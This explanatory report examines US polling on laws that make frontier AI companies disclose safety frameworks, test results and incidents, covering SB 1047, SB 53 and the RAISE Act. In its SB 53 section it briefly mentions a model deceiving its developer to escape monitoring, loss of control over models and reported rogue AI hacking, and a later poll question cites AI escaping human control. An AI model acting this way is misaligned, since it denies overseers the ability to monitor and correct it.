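# Public opinion polling on requiring AI companies to disclose safety practices

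## What would the laws make AI companies disclose, and who has polled on them?

An AI disclosure law requires the companies that train the most powerful AI systems to publish, or report to government, their safety plans, test results or serious incidents. Since 2023, advocacy groups, business lobbies, universities and commercial pollsters have asked Americans whether they want such laws. Campaigners have cited the results in debates over California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and over California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in 2025. Support varies widely between polls, from 28% to 78% for SB 1047 alone. Pollsters have also used the term "AI safety" for quite different proposals.

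### Five things a law can demand

A legislature can require an AI company to publish its safety framework, which is its written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT). It can also require the company to publish test results and to report to a government office when something goes wrong. A pure disclosure law only requires companies to share this kind of information.

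Other laws regulate what the company does. They may require pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before the company offers it to users. They may also require government approval for release, ban the release of models that are too risky, or make the company liable for the harm a model causes.

Testing and disclosure are separate demands. A company can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a framework that promises very little testing. A poll respondent who says AI companies should test their products has therefore not said who should see the results.

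### SB 1047: testing, audits and liability

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 passed the legislature at the end of August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, and some costly modifications of those models.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained most of the five demands. Before training a model, a company had to write a "safety and security protocol" (the bill's term for a safety framework), publish a redacted copy, and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It also had to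 report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the company would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report.

Under the bill, the company would have judged the risk for itself, without needing a licence, and the Attorney General could have sued afterwards for damages and penalties. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest newly trained model the bill covered, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

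Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

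### SB 53: publication, with exceptions

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on that report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, drops the cost test, and calls any company above the threshold a frontier developer. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties.

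The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies to disclose some information to the public and some only to the state. A large developer must post a safety framework on its website covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it guards unreleased models against theft. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. On this one point, SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have made companies keep detailed test records and tell the Attorney General the outcome, but not publish either. Smaller frontier developers need only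 post basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Two kinds of document go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and not to the public:

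- Summaries of the catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its own models, normally every three months.
- Reports of "critical safety incidents", within 15 days of discovery. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Both are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first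 rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a 2026 OpenAI hacking incident, an omission Wiener regards as a mistake.

SB 53 requires a company to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The law sets no testing standard, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a published promise to test becomes enforceable. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law creates no new liability for harm done by AI, as Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, states.

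Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. A pollster who described the bill accurately in early summer 2025 could therefore have described a different version from the one that was signed.

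### The RAISE Act, and what has happened since

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a negotiated amendment that followed on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

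The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the rules on redaction and confidential reports. Unlike SB 53, it requires companies to describe their safety practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its operating costs. They may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. Registration covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the office does not approve models.

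| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, in detail, with redactions |
| Publish test results | No, but a redacted audit report | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Report incidents to government | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
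| Test before release | Yes | Only as the company's own framework provides | Only as the company's own framework provides |
| Approval or liability | No approval; ban on release at unreasonable risk; damages | No approval; no new liability for harm | Registration, no approval; no private lawsuits under the act |

Illinois has since joined the two states with a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California has begun to move back towards SB 1047. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order covers mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California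 State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Polls about testing and shutdown powers are therefore relevant to a current proposal again.

### How pollsters arrive at a percentage

Pollsters traditionally draw respondents at random from the whole population, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers. Many polls on AI bills instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. Panels are quick and cheap, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster cannot see. People who fill in web surveys are especially unlikely to be perfectly typical on a question about technology.

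Pollsters correct some imbalances in a sample by weighting the answers. If a sample contains too few people without a college degree, each of their answers counts for more than one. Weighting can correct for education or past voting, but not for a trait that nobody recorded. It also makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can swing it.

The margin of error expresses that precision. It is the range within which chance in sampling should move a result, usually in 95 samples out of 100. For a random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin in percentage points is

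98 / √*n*

For 1,000 people, the formula gives a margin of 3.1 points. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, polled 1,000 Californians through web panels. It reported a margin of 5.2 points in the topline, the published sheet of questions and overall results, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Solving the formula for *n* with a margin of 5.2 gives about 355, so by AIPI's own figure its poll was about as precise as a true random sample of 355 people.

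YouGov interviewed 1,136 registered voters in September 2024 for Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). It reported that its weights averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.37. This widens the margin of error by a factor of √(1 + 0.37²), or about 1.07, from 2.9 points to the 3.1 that YouGov reported. If weighting alone explains AIPI's larger margin, its weights must have varied more than three times as much. AIPI was right to report 5.2 points, because ignoring the weights would have given 3.1 for AIPI's data.

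Margins of error are much larger for subgroups. If a quarter of AIPI's effective sample were Republicans, the margin for the Republican figure would be about 10 points. Margins of error also don't account for slanted questions or unrepresentative panels, and YouGov warns about the panel problem in its note.

Poll results also depend on who is sampled. Some polls cover all adults, some registered voters, and some likely voters, whom the pollster identifies by past turnout or stated intentions. Politicians are more interested in likely voters, while a sample of all adults comes closer to "the public". A sample can also cover a wider area than the bill does. YouGov's poll for Economic Security Project Action asked a national sample what California's governor should do about a state bill, though most respondents could not vote for the governor.

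A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated positions, sometimes with a "not sure" option and sometimes without. When AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign SB 1047, 34% chose "not sure". YouGov's version of that question allowed only "sign it" or "reject it", so it counted every undecided respondent as a supporter or an opponent. Loaded questions can also affect results, because they contain a description or an argument that pushes people towards one answer.

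### Who asks, and why

Groups with a stake in the results paid for much of the polling on these bills. AIPI favours regulation of advanced AI and says it uses polls to press lawmakers. It has polled on AI policy more persistently than almost anyone, so its results appear throughout the debate.

Bill sponsors are a second source of polling. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps bring a bill forward and campaigns for it. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047, protested its veto, and later sponsored SB 53. It is an affiliate of the group that hired YouGov in September 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, commissioned its own poll on SB 1047.

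A poll's sponsor controls the wording and decides whether to publish the results, so an advocate can withhold results they dislike. Sponsorship does not by itself make a poll false.

Other pollsters had no declared side on the bills. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut runs a long-established public poll on national politics. Carnegie California belongs to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution with ties to SB 53 through its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He co-led the working group behind the law and welcomed it in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). He also contributed to *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Endowment's report on how California should carry out the law.

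YouGov runs its own surveys, but it also often fields questions that clients have written, supplying the panel and the weighting. "A YouGov poll found" therefore does not necessarily mean that YouGov wrote the questions.

Neither of the two 2024 polls mentioned that companies would have to publish their safety plans. AIPI asked Californians fifteen questions about SB 1047, on topics including testing, liability, cloud computing and emergency shutdown. YouGov's questions for Economic Security Project Action described testing, safeguards and the Attorney General's powers.

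## How many people want AI companies to be made to disclose their safety practices?

In two polls from the summer of 2026, one of them limited to Massachusetts, between 85% and 89% of respondents wanted to require AI companies to publish their safety practices. Both pollsters asked about publication separately from other measures. In earlier polls, including those closest to the debates over SB 53 and the RAISE Act, most questions were about testing or government approval, or combined testing with disclosure. No pollster appears to have made people choose between a disclosure law and a stronger one.

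### Disclosure on its own

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 89% of American adults polled supported requiring companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models, while 11% opposed it. The company's later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), reports that 55% strongly supported the requirement and 3% strongly opposed it. Verasight, a survey company, polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 at its own expense, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

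Verasight recruits some of its panel members through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers and others through online targeting, so the panel is not purely opt-in, but its members do take surveys for rewards. Because the result is so lopsided, the question's wording is a bigger concern than the panel.

The disclosure question had no "not sure" option. Many people chose that kind of answer where Verasight offered it elsewhere in the survey. 35% were unsure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and 56% did not know enough to say whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic to judge a model. Those questions are harder, and the second concerned a particular dispute, so fewer people would probably have chosen "not sure" on the disclosure question. Some of the 34% who chose plain "support" may still have had no settled view.

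The question also didn't mention any costs or exceptions. Verasight's respondents approved of publishing "the results", which goes further than the redacted summaries that SB 53 requires.

MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) stayed closer to what the laws contain, with separate results for nine duties in a proposed state law. The group interviewed 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts, drawn from the state's voter file, by telephone, text message and online between 23 June and 1 July 2026. Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would cover, sponsored the poll. Of those interviewed, 66% were strongly in favour of making big AI companies "publicly explain how they handle major risks", another 20% were somewhat in favour, and 8% were opposed. Similarly, 85% supported making companies publicly explain any major change to their safety plans.

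MassINC also asked about reports to the government, which the public might never see. According to MassINC Polling Group's one-page summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), 86% of voters supported telling the state Attorney General about serious safety problems within 15 days, and 90% supported reporting an urgent problem within 24 hours if people could soon be killed or seriously hurt.

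Another MassINC question comes closest to a poll on SB 53 and the RAISE Act as disclosure laws. MassINC told respondents that states including New York and California had adopted rules requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to officials, and asked whether Massachusetts should do something similar. It found 79% in favour and 12% opposed.

Some of this support may come from the order of the questions. Before hearing about any proposal, respondents said how likely unregulated AI was to cause serious harm, with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the examples. Mentioning that other states had acted may also have increased support. But Verasight asked about disclosure before mentioning weapons or cyberattacks and found at least as much support, so frightening questions at the start cannot fully explain it.

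Massachusetts also doesn't represent the country well. In MassINC's weighted sample, Democrats and people leaning Democratic outnumbered Republicans by 55% to 31%. Most respondents were new to the proposal. Only 13% had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the state's efforts to write AI safety rules, and 34% had heard nothing.

MassINC released the results on 20 July, a useful time for the sponsor. Three days later, the state Senate was due to debate an economic development bill that would require major AI developers to write safety frameworks. GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, reported that Anthropic has long supported stronger government oversight than many of its competitors have.

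### Disclosure mixed with testing

The main public survey in California during the SB 53 debate did not separate the two. For the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025. The Carnegie team wrote the questions, and the Omidyar Network supported the work with a grant. The margin of error is 3.4 points.

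Of these Californians, 77% agreed that government should make safety tests compulsory for the most advanced AI systems and require the companies to produce a detailed plan for preventing harm, and 57% of all respondents agreed strongly. Respondents had to agree or disagree with both proposals together, even if they cared only about testing. The question also didn't specify whether the plan would go to the public or only to the government. SB 53 requires a published plan but sets no testing standard, so what the 77% supported only partly matches the law.

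Carnegie also asked about a state policy to protect whistleblowers at technology companies, which 79% of respondents favoured and 8% opposed. This protection matters to a disclosure law because the company writes its own safety framework, and employees may be the only people who know what it has left out. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Carnegie's question was broader and covered any use of AI that violates the law. MassINC later asked about employees who report serious AI safety problems, and 88% wanted to protect them from retaliation.

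Californians were just as keen on transparency about their own data, and 83% wanted companies to tell them what personal information automated systems analyse when making important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Privacy was also the most common worry, at 72%, while 38% named the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons as one of their biggest concerns. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers were therefore not most Californians' main concern when they asked for openness.

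*NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reported that 84% of New York voters supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it, but this is the hardest result on the act to interpret. The article appeared on 9 June in Empire Report, a New York political news site, with the label "sponsored content". It does not name the sponsor or print the poll question. Matthew Shelter heads Beacon Research, which interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025. He has also worked for many years with the campaign committee of New York's Assembly Democrats.

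Shelter's description of the act mentions testing for catastrophic risks before release, reasonable safeguards, and action by the Attorney General, but not publishing anything. If Beacon described the act to voters in the same way, the 84% measures support for testing and enforcement. It would then be a poor measure of support for the amended act, which leaves testing to each company's own framework.

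The breakdown by race raises another doubt. Shelter reports support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. These figures could average 84% only if Hispanic voters made up more than half the sample, or if voters outside the three groups were far less supportive. It is impossible to tell which without Beacon's full tables.

### What earlier polls meant by "disclosure"

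The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) began polling in 2023 on proposals much stronger than disclosure. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters that July for AIPI's launch. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) relayed the first results. It reported that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 72% preferred to slow its development, while 8% wanted to speed it up. In a second release from the same survey, AIPI reported that 64% supported a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits, and 13% opposed it. A requirement to show that advanced models are safe before release was supported by 65% and opposed by 11%.

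Releases from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also use the word "disclosure", but usually with another meaning. AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* lists "disclosure of AI use" among the most popular provisions of President Biden's 2023 executive order. In December 2023, 65% wanted companies to "disclose and watermark content created by AI", according to AIPI's *Poll*. This labelling rule would tell people that a picture is artificial, but not how the company tests its models.

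In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 survey, the question closest to disclosure of safety practices was about leaks. *New Poll* reports that 69% would make it illegal for an AI company to retaliate against an employee who tells the public that the company is compromising safety. The same survey found 64% support for another labelling rule, which would make broadcasters say when a political advertisement uses AI.

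In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% preferred safety mandates, 7% preferred no regulation and 20% were unsure. Under the mandates, as worded in *AIPI Toplines*, companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards, and could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had accounted for extreme risks. This is more than SB 1047 ever required. The alternative was to regulate only users and place no rules on AI developers. The 73% is therefore not evidence of support for SB 53, which doesn't require approval.

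Other organisations asked about different kinds of transparency. The University of Maryland found 74% in favour of making companies disclose training information to the government, and Quinnipiac University (2025) found 73% who thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a long list of AI polls compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen in April 2026, includes no results on publishing safety plans or test results. Its disclosure items are about deepfakes and political advertising. Public Citizen was looking for evidence of support for regulation, so it had good reason to include such a question if it knew of one.

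### The missing poll on SB 53

No published poll about SB 53 itself is known from the months when the legislature was considering the bill. Carnegie conducted its survey during that period, but Klaus and colleagues didn't publish it until 9 October 2025, ten days after Newsom signed the bill.

Two other polls from 2025 measured support for AI safety rules, but not for SB 53 itself. In Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, a survey of 1,400 Californians carried out with the advocacy group TechEquity in April and May, 70% said that voluntary guidelines were not enough and that strong laws should force companies to make AI safe and secure, while 18% would trust companies to innovate responsibly. In September, as SB 53 approached its final votes, the advocacy group Demand Progress polled a national sample for its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). In that survey,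 76% said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 12% said they should not. Such a requirement would be much stricter than anything in SB 53, and none of the survey's four AI questions asked about disclosure.

Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release makes the case for the bill through endorsements, including those of Bruce Reed, head of AI at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit. Supporters may have had less need of polls because the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

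### Party and age

Republicans support disclosure almost as often as Democrats but less strongly. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans want companies to disclose test results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those figures combine strong and mild support. The Carnegie survey reports the two separately for whistleblower protection, which 86% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans favoured. Strong support was 71% among Democrats but only 56% among Republicans.

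The pattern was similar in Massachusetts. Koczela (2026), in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, found that strong support for the nine proposed duties averaged 75% among Democrats, 56% among Republicans and 71% among everyone else. (GBH mistakenly reported 56% as the average for all respondents, which was 68%.) In the Beacon poll, support for the RAISE Act was lowest among unaffiliated voters, at 71%, compared with 82% among Republicans and 87% among Democrats.

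The evidence on age is less consistent. Verasight found that support for publishing test results rose from 83% among adults under 30 to 96% among those aged 65 and over, while strong support rose from 47% to 63%. Opposition was 17% in the youngest group and about 4% in the oldest. In Massachusetts, age made almost no difference, with average strong support between 66% and 70% in every age group. The two measures differ, since the Massachusetts average covers fines and internal checks as well as publication, but a large national age gap should still have been partly visible there.

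### Disclosure against stronger rules

Verasight and MassINC both asked about stronger measures alongside disclosure, so their results allow a comparison within each poll.

| Requirement | Poll | Strongly support | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | Verasight | 55% | 89% |
| Independent review before deployment | Verasight | 53% | 89% |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight | 45% | 81% |
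| Publicly explain how major risks are handled | MassINC | 66% | 86% |
| Regularly check whether systems could cause very serious harm | MassINC | 70% | 84% |
| Check whether safety steps are working | MassINC | 70% | 85% |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | MassINC | 56% | 77% |

Support for publication and support for checking are about equal in both polls. Support is eight or nine points lower for the power to block a system and for fines, although large majorities still want both. MassINC also asked about a package of risk assessments, published safety plans, incident reports and penalties, which 75% supported and 13% opposed. That is four points below support for rules like California's and New York's, which MassINC had described as covering only publication and incident reporting. The gap is small and could be due to the mention of other states in the question about those rules.

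These results don't show that people prefer disclosure to stronger measures, because respondents rated each measure separately and could approve of all of them. People also seem to approve readily of measures aimed at AI companies. When Verasight asked half its sample about an unnamed senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, 69% were in favour. MassINC's respondents were much less supportive of helping the industry, with 50% for and 31% against a state innovation fund that would give money to companies developing or using AI, among others. They were not simply agreeing to every proposal, but part of the support for disclosure probably reflects a general wish to restrain AI companies.

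A forced choice would be a better test, but the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has used that format without offering disclosure as an option. Its January 2025 poll asked respondents to compare three approaches in pairs: a temporary ban on larger systems, safety mandates with government approval, and no regulation of developers. Respondents preferred mandates to the ban by 58% to 20%, and the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. They could not choose an option between mandates and no regulation, such as a law that makes companies publish their plans but lets them decide when to release a model. In June 2026 AIPI again found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory standards to a deregulatory approach (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

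The largest survey to make people set priorities suggests that they favour accountability over openness. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, in November and December 2025, to pick up to three things that should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. The most popular answers were legal liability for harm (47%), putting safety ahead of growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slower development for the sake of safety (27%). Disclosure is not among those four, but Anthropic's summary omits the less popular answers, so it is unclear whether disclosure was an option.

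## Why did polls on SB 1047 find support as low as 28% and as high as 78%?

The pollsters described the bill in very different ways. Support was 77% or 78% when they mentioned only safety tests, safeguards and enforcement. It was between 59% and 70% when they gave arguments from both sides, and 28% when they mentioned only a new agency, fines and companies leaving California.

At least seven polls asked about SB 1047 in 2024. The earliest was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned it, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the lowest support, from a poll by the firm Bold Decision. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted that poll just before the final votes. The AI Policy Institute published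 the results of the last poll in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, agreed on the wording with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

| Pollster and backer | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents heard | Support / oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, California | Tests, safeguards, enforcement; no opposing argument | 77% / not given | – |
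| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% / 20% | 75% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, California | Question not printed in the press release | 65% / 25% | 72% |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, California | New agency, fines, companies leaving; no supporting argument | 28% / 46% | 38% |
| AIPI | Late August | Statewide, size not given | Tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 70% / not given | – |
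| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters, nationwide | Nearly the same text as Binder's; no opposing argument | 78% / 12% | 87% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, California | Protocols, audits, new board, lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% / 25% | 71% |

The last column leaves out people who answered "not sure" or "neutral". Without them, AIPI's results barely changed over the summer. Between July and early August, support and opposition both rose by five or six points because fewer people were undecided. The 70% from late August is harder to judge, since The American Prospect reported it without exact dates, a sample size or the level of opposition.

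### Chance and sampling

Bold Decision began interviewing four days after the AI Policy Institute finished its early-August poll. Both questioned about 1,000 Californians online, yet their results were 37 points apart. To estimate how far chance alone could separate two polls, statisticians combine the two margins of error, here 4.9 points for AIPI and 3.1 for Bold Decision:

√(4.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 5.8 points

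Bold Decision's margin of error is probably too small, because it is exactly what the formula gives for a perfect random sample of 1,005 people, with no allowance for weighting. But even doubling it would raise the combined margin only to about 8 points, and the gap between 28% and 78% is 50 points, more than six times as large.

Differences between the samples are also unlikely to explain the gap. Binder contacted Californians from the voter file in May, by telephone and online, in English and Spanish. YouGov interviewed a national online sample in September. Both polls used nearly the same description of the bill, and they found 77% and 78% support. The simpler explanation is that the wording mattered far more than who answered, though errors in the two samples might have cancelled out by luck.

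### The supporters' question

Binder and YouGov told respondents that the bill would require companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or face action by the Attorney General. This fairly described part of the bill but mentioned no costs or critics. Binder then told respondents more about the bill's main provisions, and support rose to 82%.

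Economic Security Project Action, which sponsored the YouGov poll, publicised an even higher figure in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80% comes from the follow-up question on signing the bill, for which the published results show no "not sure" answer. When AIPI allowed that answer in July, 52% wanted Newsom to sign and 14% wanted a veto, according to the toplines on the Future of Life Institute website. Excluding unsure respondents raises AIPI's figure for signing to 79%, almost the same as YouGov's.

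Leaving out an "unsure" option did little to raise support in YouGov's poll. In the Economic Security Project Action toplines, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. When everyone had to choose between signing and rejecting it, 80% chose "sign" and 20% chose "reject", so most of the undecided seem to have chosen "reject".

### The Chamber's question

Bold Decision primed respondents to view the AI industry favourably before it mentioned the bill. It reminded them of California's history as a technology leader and cited an estimate that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, more than half the number of jobs California had at the time. It then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important.

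The next question described SB 1047 as a law to create a state agency that would decide how companies can develop AI models. It said that "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such "burdensome regulations" could drive investment and jobs out of California. Respondents were not told about safety tests or catastrophic harm.

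Denise Davis, replying to critics for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties developers could face. She was partly right, since the bill did provide for a new state body at the time and its fines could reach tens of millions of dollars. But the bill covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that can spend that much on one model is not a small startup in any ordinary sense.

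Senator Scott Wiener called Bold Decision's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". His complaint about the wording is fair, although the poll was a real survey rather than a push poll, which is a campaign message disguised as research. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine it was surprising that such a question had produced only 46% opposition.

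The Chamber also gave the result to Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full wording, so the newsletter's readers could not check the question. Rosenblatt went beyond the data by writing in the poll's summary that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 could hamper innovation and hurt jobs. Bold Decision did not ask voters whether they had that concern in any of the five questions in the memo, but had suggested it to them in the question about the bill.

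### A question that a critic helped to write

Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and was sceptical of AI regulation. He and Colson wrote their questions after opponents of the bill criticised earlier polls. They gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify). They also gave the supporters' argument that future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

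This is strong evidence that more Californians supported the bill than opposed it after hearing a short description that a critic accepted. If the 62% is a reasonable benchmark, the supporters' wording raised measured support by about 15 points and the Chamber's lowered it by 34.

Support weakened as respondents heard more. When Colson and Ball gave further arguments, including that lawmakers should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Colson and Ball then named supporters, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and critics, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and many AI startups. After that, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead had fallen to 15 points, from 37 before the further arguments.

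The later questions asked which side people agreed with more, not whether they supported the bill. That change alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because when AIPI made the same change in July and repeated the same arguments, the supporters' lead stayed at about 40 points. A long public campaign against SB 1047 might also have reduced support.

The Chamber's Bold Decision poll also found that 51% thought AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. When Colson and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to lead and 34% wanted only federal regulation. The results may differ because many people prefer a national law but would accept a state law until one exists.

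Colson and Ball did not ask about publishing safety plans, though they might well have agreed on it. On a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Ball called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry. After the veto, he suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller proposals, possibly including transparency requirements, in a passage included in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post sympathetic to the bill. AIPI came closer in early August, when it asked whether companies should be allowed to black out parts of their published safety plans.

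### Does support survive opposing arguments?

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters nationwide about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

| Form of oversight | Case against it in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety measures, or no regulation of developers | None | 78% | 8% |
| Companies must test before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
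| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Need to innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign rivals | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review under an executive order | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
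| Government experts test for national security risks | Too much government influence, slower development | 59% | 23% |

In the question that produced 78% support, the AI Policy Institute described the safety measures as protection against biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, mentioned no cost, and gave not regulating developers as the only alternative. The institute says that its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection, but this one did not.

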